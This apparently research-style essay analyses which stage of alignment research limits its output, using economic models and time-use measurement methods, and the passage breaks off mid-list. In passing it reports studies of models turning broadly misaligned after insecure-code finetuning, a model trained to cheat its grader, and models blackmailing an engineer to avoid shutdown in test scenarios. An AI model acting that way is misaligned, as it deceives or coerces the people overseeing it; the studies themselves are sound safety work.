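# Measuring which stage limits alignment research throughput

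## The question and the competing answers

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. A project involves choosing a question, designing a test, building it, running it and judging the result. Any of these stages can delay the rest. Researchers disagree about which one is the bottleneck now, and the disagreement matters because money and AI tools relieve some shortages much more easily than others.

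Most current alignment research studies language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train them on enormous amounts of text, then train them further to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful requests. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. An AI agent is a language model that has tools, such as the ability to run code or search the web, and works through many steps toward a goal. Compute is the computing power all this uses, and research compute is the part used for experiments rather than for training or serving products. In an alignment experiment, a researcher changes something about a model or its situation and measures whether its behavior moves toward or away from what its developers intended, usually with an unchanged model for comparison.

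### One project, from worry to result

In 2024, researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, were studying how much language models know about themselves. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they wanted to find out whether a model knows when it is aligned and when it isn't. They couldn't test that question directly, so they started with a smaller one. They finetuned GPT-4o, the model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, by training it a little further on a small, specialized dataset. The examples showed people choosing a 50 percent chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, and never used the word "risk". When the researchers asked the finetuned model to describe how it made decisions, its answers included "bold" and "risk-seeking".

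The team then tried computer code, assembling 6,000 requests for code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. An earlier attempt at this experiment had stalled before training began and been added to a backlog of failures. Jan Betley returned to it as a low priority while the team was strengthening a paper it had already submitted elsewhere. The finetuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It rated the security of that code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40.

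In *Finding Emergent Misalignment*, his account of the episode, Betley admits that little of it was planned. The experiment concerned code, and he doesn't know why he asked the model about its alignment. His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested testing the model's claim by asking for a napalm recipe. The model refused, and they might have stopped there, but they went on to ask for three thoughts about humans and AIs and at some point got a clearly misaligned answer.

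The team needed a series of comparisons to turn one odd answer into a finding. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that GPT-4o finetuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20 percent of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Three other finetuned models did not behave like this: one trained the same way on secure code, one trained to accept harmful requests, and one trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had openly asked for it. The last comparison led the team to suspect that the apparent intent behind the code matters as well as its content. Other groups produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40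 percent. *Nature* received the paper in April 2025, accepted it in November and published it in January 2026, eleven months after the team first posted its results.

The project needed ideas, and the decisive one came almost by accident. Someone also had to build the experiments, first the dataset and then all the comparison models. The project needed compute too, though access seems to have mattered more than quantity. Betley credits OpenAI's convenient finetuning service with letting the team revise its designs quickly, and the effect was much stronger in GPT-4o than in any model the team could download and run itself. Finally, the project needed judgment about which questions were worth pursuing and what the results showed. For example, someone had to recognize that a self-rating of 40 was strange enough to investigate.

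Betley thinks the team was very lucky, and we can estimate how lucky at one step. The final wording of the "three thoughts" question draws a misaligned answer only about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, ten independent tries have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one such answer, and it takes 59 tries to raise the chance to 95 percent. Generating 59 short answers costs almost nothing, so a little more compute could have replaced the luck at that step, but only if the team had already thought of the question.

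All four ingredients were therefore necessary, but it is harder to tell which was scarce. To find out, we would need to know where a small improvement would have produced more findings of this kind. We can't learn that from a single success, because the teams that came close and missed left no record of their attempts.

### Five answers

The simplest answer is that there are too few researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic report that they have far more promising directions than people to work on them, so they built AI agents to do some of the research.

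*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main shortage is earlier in the process, in formalization, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question that someone can answer with a test or a proof. On this view, the field has many concerns but has formalized too few of them.

A project by Apollo Research and OpenAI shows what formalization can involve. The vague concern was that training might teach a model to please its grader, the program that scores its answers, rather than serve its users. Good behavior alone can't settle this, since either kind of model would behave well under grading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and a company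 leadership that prefers the opposite style. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The measure is the rate at which the first copy writes the first style, minus the rate at which the second copy does. A model that always follows the grader scores 100 points, one that always follows the leadership scores −100, and one that ignores both scores about zero. To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a model that another group had deliberately trained to cheat on its tasks. On one coding style, that model scored 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The work didn't need an unusual amount of programming, and the hard part was finding a comparison that separates two motives with the same outward behavior.

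The argument that alignment research is short of compute has a mild and a strong form. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the idea that alignment is missing one clever insight and calls for ways to turn more compute into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to users' intent, which is partly a complaint about missing methods. The stronger form appears in a comment on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, which quotes an Anthropic paper on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The Anthropic researchers thought that finding every feature in a model (roughly, every concept it represents) would take much more compute than training the model had. They also weren't sure that finding every feature was the right aim, so the example shows that alignment research can use vast amounts of compute, but not that a lack of compute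 is what limits it.

Others think the limit comes at the end of the process, where there is too little ability to evaluate results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research involves many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is combining evidence from several studies. Ten studies that share a doubtful assumption are worth much less than ten independent ones, and it is hard to say how much less. If AI agents produce the studies, the agents may also share training data and blind spots, and the errors that survive will tend to be the ones human reviewers are worst at catching.

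The fifth answer is that institutions can't use the help they already have. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues this about AI labor. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues something similar about money. It says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few advisers can find and vet projects for them.

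Many of these authors work on the remedy for the shortage they describe. Wen and colleagues build automated researchers, Africa's team regards strategic judgment as its core function, and the post about grantmakers is a recruitment notice for them. That isn't necessarily bias, since people tend to work on whatever they think matters most, but it does mean that counting opinions won't do much to settle the question. More than one answer can also be true, either at the same time or in sequence. Wen and colleagues, for example, expect the constraint to move from proposing and running experiments to designing good evaluations.

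### What depends on the answer

A funder who thinks compute is scarce should buy more of it, and one who thinks there are too few engineers should hire them. Africa's diagnosis implies nearly the opposite of hiring engineers. It implies that funders should stop funding people to implement experiments and instead support senior researchers and tools that let them do more. If evaluation is the bottleneck, the money should go to people and methods for checking results. If institutions are the obstacle, all of this spending will achieve less than hoped until someone fixes them.

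Funders have so far paid for several inputs at once. When the UK government launched the Alignment Project in 2025, it offered grants of up to £1 million and as much as £5 million in cloud-computing credits. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a later total of £27 million for people, time, compute and collaboration. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60 projects. Those figures are equally consistent with a shortage of funds and a shortage of good questions. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, describes in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* how it encourages grantees to plan for larger compute budgets and higher salaries. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving, one of Bowkis's coauthors.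 Funding everything at once is reasonable for a funder who doesn't know what is scarce, but money spent on a plentiful input buys little extra research.

The answer also determines how much AI coding tools will help the field. A team that spends four weeks of a ten-week project writing code would save two weeks with tools that double its coding speed, so it could finish five projects in the time it used to need for four. But if every result has to wait for one senior researcher, who can properly assess only one project every ten weeks, faster coding would lengthen the queue for review without increasing the number of results anyone can rely on.

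### Why evidence about AI research in general is not enough

There is much more evidence about AI research in general than about alignment research, but it may not apply to alignment because the two often measure success differently. Much of the wider research aims to make models more capable, and it usually has a clear score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team trains a model, tests it on a benchmark (a standard set of problems), adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether a model will act against people's intentions in real use, when the stakes are high, and it can't safely deploy the model to find out. It has to rely on proxies, such as staged tests, signals from inside the model, or trials on weaker models, and someone must then judge how well the proxy reflects behavior in real use.

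*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a proxy can differ from what it is meant to measure. The researchers wanted to stop Anthropic's models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which the models sometimes did in fictional dilemmas. Training on scenarios closely resembling the test reduced the rate of misbehavior from 22 percent to 15, and examples that also displayed good ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3. In capabilities research that would normally count as a success. But training directly on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. A far smaller dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, did equally well on the test and better on a broader assessment. Anyone who measured research output by improvement on the original test would have rated the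 two approaches the same.

Alignment and capabilities research differ in degree in how people evaluate them. Joe Carlsmith describes three kinds of research. In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a clear metric improved, and much capabilities research is of this kind. In normal science, they judge whether a hypothesis fits the data or a result is interesting. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research here, along with some capabilities research. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle much, so people have to rely on thinking the question through. Some alignment research is conceptual, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record at this kind much weaker.

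Some alignment work can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that public benchmarks already exist for faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that results on such problems may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

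Evidence about building and running experiments probably carries over to alignment research fairly well, because finetuning a model takes much the same code and chips whatever the purpose. Evidence about output carries over badly, because measuring progress by benchmark gains leaves out results such as the discovery that a test alignment researchers favor is misleading.

Direct measurements of alignment teams are scarce. Chen and colleagues, who work on automating alignment research, concede that whether automation speeds progress toward aligned AI "is hard to measure". Most of the evidence is indirect: surveys, spending figures, AI companies' reports about their own staff, trials of coding tools on other kinds of work, and recollections such as that of Betley, who cannot explain why he asked the question that led to his discovery.

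## Defining the stages, the output and what it means to limit it

Betley's account mixes several kinds of work, as most people's recollections of a project would. Measuring where such a project slows down requires separating the kinds of work, deciding what counts as output, and defining what it means for one kind to limit the rest.

### Dividing the work into stages

The most detailed public list of AI research tasks is in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It covers research at the leading AI companies and has more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running experiments and systems, analyzing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same categories to sort the work its researchers hand to AI agents. O\*NET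 itself is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Economists who study automation usually start from it, but its entries are too broad to help much here. For example, one task for research computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software".

Epoch's researchers also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person drives the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request and a person approves the output. At 5, AI needs little or no human involvement. The researchers call the ratings quite subjective, and they drew up the task list by reading and brainstorming, not by watching people work. The ratings leave out how long a task takes and how much depends on it, so a task could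 rise from 2 to 5 without anyone finishing a project sooner.

Epoch AI's researchers split a task if AI might plausibly take over two parts of it at very different times. They went into more detail on tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about those. This rule suits a forecast of automation, but to find a limiting stage, it makes more sense to split a task wherever its parts depend on different people or resources. For example, running an experiment includes waiting for chips and monitoring the training run for faults, and buying compute shortens the wait without reducing the monitoring.

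The five stages of an alignment project, from choosing a question to judging the result, match Epoch's first five categories fairly well. Writing up can take long enough that its time should be recorded separately. Alignment teams rarely do some of the tasks Epoch lists, such as keeping a company's products online. Epoch's list also needs additions, because it describes companies that mostly know what they are trying to improve.

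The main addition is formalization, which falls between deciding and designing. Without its own line in a time record, this work would be split between those two stages. The Apollo Research and OpenAI team was formalizing when it worked out that swapping two invented preferences would separate two motives, since this was neither choosing a topic nor writing an engineering specification.

A list of stages for alignment research also needs an entry for checking that a test measures the concern behind it. This work is easy to miss because much of it happens inside other tasks. Bowkis and colleagues class writing code for an experiment as a crisp task, meaning one where experts can verify success and reliably agree on the right answer. But they imagine an AI agent that saves a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model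 that it is being tested. The code would run perfectly, but the result could be worthless. A time record would show only the hours spent building the test.

Bowkis and colleagues name another task that belongs to no single project, steering a body of research. Someone has to ask whether each direction is still worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Auditors who collect records project by project will miss this work unless they also ask the people who allocate staff and money.

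### Choosing a measure of output

Throughput is useful output per unit of time, but usefulness is hard to define. The outputs that are easiest to count, such as lines of code, are often the least informative. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists several ways code counts can exaggerate progress. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten software developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. For example, Kwa's colleagues have diagrammed all the dependencies between tasks in a project, and have redone a project's entire statistical method to make one check.

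Papers are a better unit, since a paper at least contains a result that somebody thought worth reporting. But counting papers weights a minor variation the same as a discovery that changes what other people work on, and it omits failed attempts that might have saved others from repeating them. Publication delays also make the count lag behind the research. The insecure-code result would have entered a count of journal papers in 2026, almost a year after the team posted it. The count is also becoming easier to inflate. Bowkis and colleagues list false but convincing mathematical proofs and oversold, incomplete work among the errors of current AI models, and either could end up in a paper that is counted.

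Completed experiments are quicker to count. OpenAI reports that the number per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. It also notes that its available compute had grown significantly, so the increase can't be credited to AI tools alone. It is also unclear what counts as one experiment. If Betley's team had asked its "three thoughts" question 59 times, that could have been one experiment or 59. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists experiments under outputs, next to lines of code and an index of model capability. That index is close to the real goal for a company that wants more capable models, but alignment research has no equivalent.

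Another option is to count methods that developers adopt. This comes closer to measuring usefulness, and it fits OpenAI's description of much of AI research as work toward getting an improvement into one of its core models. But like benchmark gains, it would miss the discovery that a popular test is misleading, which may give developers nothing to adopt. Adoption can also spread mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, which 19th-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Developers could similarly adopt an alignment method because it scores well, then find later that it disappoints. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges this risk. It checked for side effects only in math, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and did not test whether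 the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The remaining option is to ask experts how much progress a piece of work represents. Expert ratings can cover any kind of result, including a negative one, but experts disagree a great deal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. Researchers who rated the same two proposals separately agreed on which was better 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them, but agreement across all the revised judgments was 49 percent, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was 68 percent among revised judgments in which the researcher expressed strong confidence, and an estimated 77 percent on a final set of pairs of proposals also filtered for a score gap of at least two points. Finished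 results may be easier to rate than proposals, but I expect ratings like these to pick up large differences in value and miss small ones.

Agreement isn't the same as being right, either. If all the raters share a blind spot, they will agree and be wrong together.

The choice of output measure also determines which stages can be limiting. If output means completed experiments, judging results can never limit it, because experiments are counted before anyone judges their results. A team using this measure could buy compute, see its output rise and conclude that compute had been the constraint, while unread results piled up. A workable compromise for a single team is to count findings that someone outside the project has checked, and to have several people sort them into a few coarse grades of importance. The team should set the rules for counting and grading before it looks at the data.

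### Output elasticity

People often call a stage a bottleneck because it takes a long time or because everyone complains about it. Output elasticity is more precise. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of AI systems that help to build better ones, define an elasticity as the percentage change in an output that results from a one percent change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. In symbols, for output Y and input X:

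elasticity = (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y)

If a 1 percent improvement in judging raises output by 0.4 percent, judging has an elasticity of 0.4. The limiting stage is the one with the highest elasticity.

The definition covers only small changes from where a team is now, and it leaves out cost. If making judging 1 percent better costs £10,000 and making building 1 percent better costs £1,000, building is the better purchase even if its elasticity is half that of judging.

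We can observe an elasticity directly only by changing something and watching the result. To infer one from time records or spending, we need a model of how the stages combine. Four simple models are useful, and they can imply different limiting stages for the same team.

### Stages in series

Suppose one researcher does every stage in turn. The time for a project is then the sum of the times for its stages. If stage i originally took a fraction f<sub>i</sub> of the total and becomes s<sub>i</sub> times faster, the whole project speeds up by

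speedup = 1 / (f<sub>1</sub>/s<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>/s<sub>2</sub> + … )

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Take an invented project of 100 hours, 60 of which go to building, and let AI tools make building ten times faster:

| Stage | Hours before | Hours after | Share of time after (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 5 | 5 | 11% |
| Designing a test | 10 | 10 | 22% |
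| Building it | 60 | 6 | 13% |
| Running it | 10 | 10 | 22% |
| Judging the result | 15 | 15 | 33% |
| Total | 100 | 46 | 100% |

The researcher now finishes projects 100/46 = 2.17 times as fast. Even if building took no time, the other 40 hours would remain, so the speedup could never exceed 2.5 times. Judging used to take 15 percent of the time and now takes 33 percent, although the researcher does as much of it as before.

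In this model, a stage's output elasticity equals its current share of the time. If judging becomes 1 percent faster, it takes about 0.15 hours less, which is 0.33 percent of 46 hours, so output rises by about 0.33 percent. More generally, let T be the current total time and t<sub>i</sub> the current time for stage i. Making the stage 1 percent faster cuts T by about 1 percent of t<sub>i</sub>, which is t<sub>i</sub>/T percent of T. Output per hour is 1/T, so it rises by the same percentage.

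The elasticities therefore shift as the tools improve. Halving the time spent on judging would have raised output by 8 percent before the tools arrived, compared with 19 percent afterward.

When the equality holds, a time record is enough to find the limiting stage. Of the four models, only the series model guarantees it. The equality can also hold in others, such as Kwa's, if people divide their time to maximize output. An auditor who reads elasticities straight from a time record is therefore assuming either that the stages run in series or that the team already allocates its time optimally.

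The series model also shows why the choice of stages matters. Building is clearly the limiting stage when its original 60 hours count as one stage. If we split them into four tasks of 15 hours each, those tasks tie with judging, even though the project hasn't changed. It is safer to report the elasticities of all the stages than to name only the one that ranks first.

### Stages in parallel

Larger teams often have different people or machines working on each stage at the same time. Suppose that each month a team can produce 20 testable ideas, run 8 experiments and assess 5 results. If each finding needs one idea, one experiment and one assessment, the team produces 5 findings a month, because its output equals the smallest of the three capacities.

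More compute would not increase the team's output. It might raise the number of experiments from 8 to 12 a month, but the team would still assess only 5, so its backlog would grow by 7 a month instead of 3. The elasticity of output is 1 for assessment and zero for every other stage.

Time records can be badly misleading in such a team. Suppose it has six people who build and run experiments and one who assesses the results. Only a seventh of the team's hours go to assessment, yet assessment is the only stage that limits output. The series model would put assessment's elasticity at 0.14.

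The model assumes less flexibility than most real teams have. An engineer with spare time can usually learn to do some of the checks, and a reviewer with a long queue can skim. Still, anyone who has waited months for a busy supervisor to read a draft should recognize the pattern.

### Compute and labor as partial substitutes

The series and parallel models both treat the amount of each kind of work as fixed, but researchers can often make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. A team with few chips can think harder about which experiments to run, try its ideas on small models first, or stop unpromising runs early. A team with few people can run a broad search instead of choosing experiments carefully.

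Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, which is a different quantity from output elasticity. It measures how easily one input can replace another. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either holds back output however much there is of the other. Above 1, they are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that keeps σ constant. With equal weights on compute C and labor L, it is

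output = (½C<sup>r</sup> + ½L<sup>r</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup>, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of C times L. Suppose a team starts with one unit of each, so that its output is also 1, and then adds labor while its compute stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with twice the labor | With ten times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
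| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | No ceiling |

A team that doubled its staff would have trouble telling these cases apart, because ordinary variation between projects would hide the difference between 1.33 and 1.46. The difference is large at ten times the labor, which AI agents might provide. Estimates from small changes in labor are therefore a weak guide to what happens when AI labor becomes abundant.

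The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers how much faster AI progress could become with unlimited AI researchers and no new hardware. Under the same equal weights, the maximum is 2 times the current pace when σ is 0.5, 4 times at 0.67, 32 times at 0.83 and more than 1,000 times at 0.91. Nobody can measure σ in research precisely enough to tell which of these maximums applies.

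A reply to the post makes the more basic objection that the result depends on where you start. In its example, a world has today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. Bob could apply the same formula to his own situation and conclude that even billions of brilliant colleagues would speed up progress by only about four times. Yet the real world, with far fewer researchers than that, is clearly making progress much more than four times as fast as Bob would. I think the objection is right. At the starting point, each input's output elasticity equals its weight, so choosing equal weights assumes that compute and labor limit research equally today, when an audit is supposed to find out whether they do.

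Output elasticities change when the inputs change. If σ is 0.5, doubling labor lowers labor's elasticity from 0.5 to 0.33, and compute becomes the limiting input. If σ is 2, doubling labor raises its elasticity to 0.59, and labor becomes the limiting input despite the increase.

How we measure compute also matters. Whitfill and Wu consider a version in which research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If research compute doubles while the largest model takes four times as much compute to train, the company can run only half as many such experiments. Their estimates of σ were well above 1 for raw compute and near zero for these large experiments. Alignment teams may face the same issue when a problem shows up mainly in the strongest models, as the effect of insecure code did in GPT-4o.

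### Judgment as a multiplier

All the models so far treat one experiment as being as good as another. But researchers with the same hours and the same chips can learn very different amounts, because some of them choose better questions and read the answers better. A simple way to include this is

output = number of experiments × average value of an experiment

with judgment determining the average value. Suppose a team runs 8 experiments a month and one of them leads to a useful finding. If better choices raise the success rate from one in eight to one in four, output doubles without any extra experiments. Tools that let the team run 16 experiments would also double it, as long as the extra ones were equally good. With both changes, output would quadruple.

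Judgment has an elasticity of 1 in this model, no matter how little time it takes. The number of experiments also has an elasticity of 1 in the model, but its elasticity is probably lower in practice because a sensible team runs its most promising experiments first. If total value grows only with the square root of the number of experiments, doubling that number raises output by 41 percent. Its elasticity is then 0.5, which makes judgment the limiting factor.

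That conclusion comes almost entirely from how the model defines judgment. It defines a 1 percent improvement in judgment as whatever raises the value of the average experiment by 1 percent, without specifying how to do it. A funder can buy 1 percent more compute tomorrow, but I don't know what it would mean to buy 1 percent more judgment.

The model separates slow reviewing from inaccurate reviewing, which are easy to confuse. Slow reviewing is a capacity problem and belongs in the series or parallel model. If a reviewer is wrong, speeding up the reviews only produces wrong verdicts sooner.

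### Telling the models apart

Queues are the most visible clue to which model applies. In the parallel model, work piles up in front of one stage while people at later stages wait for work. Adding capacity at other stages may lengthen the queue but doesn't change the number of checked findings. In the series model, no queue forms because the same person carries each project through every stage. A speedup at any stage shortens the project by a predictable amount, so if we know how much faster building has become, we can calculate how much sooner projects should finish and compare that with when they did finish.

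Under partial substitution, when a team gains staff but no compute, the new people design smaller and more careful experiments instead of waiting for chips. For the multiplier model, the evidence would be a difference in the value of results between people who had similar time and compute. Measuring that difference requires noisy expert ratings, so this is the hardest of the four models to test.

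Kwa shows how much a record of contributors' time can add. According to Anthropic, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In the series model, each project needs a fixed amount of code, so the amount of code can grow only as fast as the number of projects. If contributors used to spend half their time coding, the number of projects could at most double, even if coding took no time. The amount of code could then grow eightfold only if the extra code served no real purpose.

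Kwa then considers a model in which coding and other work can partly replace each other. If the extra code is as useful as the old, researchers' total output rises by a factor of 2.75, 2.83 or 2.91 when the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, 1 or 2. These results are almost identical, but the share of time that researchers now spend coding would be 17, 50 or 83 percent, which a few weeks of records could easily distinguish. The calculation assumes that people divide their time to produce the most research. Kwa doubts that they do, partly because writing code with AI is fun.

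In most teams, the stages will limit output in a mixture of ways. A researcher may do the stages of each project one after another while sharing a compute cluster and a senior reviewer with ten colleagues, and the quality of everyone's ideas may multiply the team's total output.

### Why the limit moves and how stages can share it

Successfully speeding up the limiting stage tends to shift the limit to another stage. In the 100-hour project, once building becomes more than four times faster, it takes less than the 15 hours spent on judging, and judging becomes the largest stage. At exactly four times faster, the two stages share the limit, each with an elasticity of 0.27.

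When stages run in parallel, two of them can limit output together. Suppose a team can run 8 experiments but assess only 5. If it raises its assessments to 8, output also rises to 8. Adding only compute or only reviewers would then not raise output further, although losing either would reduce it. If the team tested each addition separately, it would wrongly conclude that neither limited output.

AI automation can produce a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of complementary tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. The tasks left to people cap total output even with unlimited compute for running AI researchers. With the paper's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the cap is about 6 times what the people could produce alone if AI can do half of the tasks, and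 about 35 times if it can do three quarters. Progress therefore needs both more AI labor and a wider range of tasks that AI can do, and whichever grows more slowly determines the rate of progress in the long run. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could also limit output.

The limit also depends on how long people have to adjust. Davidson notes that economists usually find more substitution between labor and equipment over long periods, and cites the explanation that firms eventually reorganize production around whatever is abundant. An alignment team that gets a hundred AI agents may spend the first month waiting for its one reviewer. Over a year it could train more reviewers or choose projects that are easier to check, although by then it may be short of compute.

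## Recording where researchers' time goes

When one person carries a project through every stage, a time record is enough to find the limiting stage, and it is still a useful start for larger teams. Alignment teams have published very few time records, and most of what we know about how AI researchers spend their days comes from asking a handful of them.

### What researchers have reported

The most detailed interviews concern AI research in general. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) reports hour-long interviews with eight researchers and engineers, conducted for Epoch AI. Four had helped develop large language models, and the others included an interpretability specialist. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that this work took little time. All eight called engineering and debugging important and time-consuming.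 One expected a fairly complex training method to need five rounds of debugging. Another, quoted in the shorter write-up, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, had spent at least a month implementing variants of one model component.

The interviews took place before AI agents wrote much of the code, so they describe an earlier way of working. They also didn't measure how long tasks took. Owen names this as a natural next step, but acknowledges that it is unclear how to time the creation of hypotheses, which overlaps with designing experiments and studying other people's work.

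That overlap can change the answer a great deal. *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a post from the organization Nonlinear, describes the working days of ten AI safety researchers. One of them, Ethan Perez, said his projects took about a month of brainstorming, one to six months of implementation, and about a month of final experiments and writing. Brainstorming was therefore a substantial part of each project, roughly an eighth to a third of the time. But it included a lot of reading, note-taking and conversation, so someone who counted only the hours spent forming hypotheses would have reported much less time.

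The ten were not a random sample, and at least one of the interviews dates from early 2022. Their days varied with the kind of research. On empirical days, Alex Turner spent about six hours coding, one reading and one or two in conversation. On theory days, he split his time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking.

A survey from March 2022 found the same divide. A group that wanted to build AI tools for alignment researchers asked them what tasks they did, how they divided their time, when they got their insights and what frustrated them most. Only 22 people replied, and about half of them published mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website that carries a lot of theoretical work. Overall, respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming. Those who did programming or interpretability spent by far the most time on coding and debugging, which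 one estimated took up 70 to 75 percent of their interpretability work.

Respondents named obstacles at nearly every stage: too much to read, slow writing, difficulty formulating problems, slow coding and a lack of feedback. One respondent's biggest obstacle was not knowing whether an idea was good. Several said their most valuable activity took very little time. One spent half their time programming experiments and 15 percent developing ideas, but thought the ideas probably had the most impact. Another spent less than 2 percent of their time discussing ideas but valued that most.

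No alignment team or training program appears to have published better time-use data since then. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how they divided their working time, but its report on the survey doesn't analyze the answers.

### Ways to collect the data

A recall survey asks people to estimate how they spent the past week or month. It takes perhaps ten minutes per person and can cover work that leaves no trace on a computer, but people are bad at making these estimates. METR checked its survey responses for signs of bad data, such as contradictory answers, and the most common problem by far was a logically impossible allocation of working time. The check was lenient, flagging people only if the lowest figures consistent with their answers added up to at least 150 percent of their time. Even a total of 300 percent added only two penalty points, and METR removed people only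 if they had more than five. Requiring answers to add up to 100 percent would prevent impossible totals, but the shares could still be wrong.

The wording of the questions also limits what a survey can show. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks employees how Claude changes the time they spend on each task, and what percentage of their work involves Claude, in bands such as 20 to 40 percent. Answers about change don't show how many hours a task takes. Even when a survey is anonymous, a job title is often enough to identify someone in a team of seven.

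At the end of each morning and afternoon, people write down in a diary what they did. This takes five to ten minutes a day and captures work that software would miss, such as an hour spent thinking on a walk. The entries are reliable only if people write them regularly, and a diary filled in for the whole week on Friday is effectively a recall survey. People may also make their days look better if they expect a manager to read the diary.

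With random prompts, people report what they are doing at a few random moments each day, so the method relies very little on memory. With 200 replies, the estimate for an activity that takes 10 percent of a team's time would range from roughly 6 to 14 percent, or more widely if replies from the same person or day resemble each other. Prompts easily miss rare events. If someone spends one hour of a 40-hour week making a decision and receives 20 prompts that week, there is about a 60 percent chance that all of them will miss it. Prompts also interrupt concentrated thought, and people may resent them in the evening, when some of their best thinking happens.

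Calendars and computer records take researchers no extra work to produce, because they already exist. A calendar shows that a meeting was planned, but seldom whether it was about choosing a question or fixing a bug. Logs of conversations with AI agents contain much more detail. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 such logs from seven technical staff. It estimated how long each person had worked with the agents by counting the ten-minute windows in which they had typed a message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was running several agents at the same time.

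This rule avoids giving one person a 30-hour day, but it can overcount or undercount work. A single short message counts as ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading an agent's results counts as nothing. The logs also left out other coding agents, chat assistants and all work done without AI. Counting finished code is even worse, since for one staff member the lines committed each day explained only about 46 percent of the variation in the amount of work that the logs implied. Logs can also be highly sensitive, since they may contain unpublished ideas and frank remarks about colleagues.

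OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. This figure measures how much the agents ran but doesn't show what the people were doing, so it can't replace a record of human time.

Finally, software can classify what is on a researcher's screen. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose this as one of 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies have automated their research. An AI system would sort screen activity into categories, and the company would report the median and mean share of time for each. Eight categories cover ordinary research:

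- writing and debugging code
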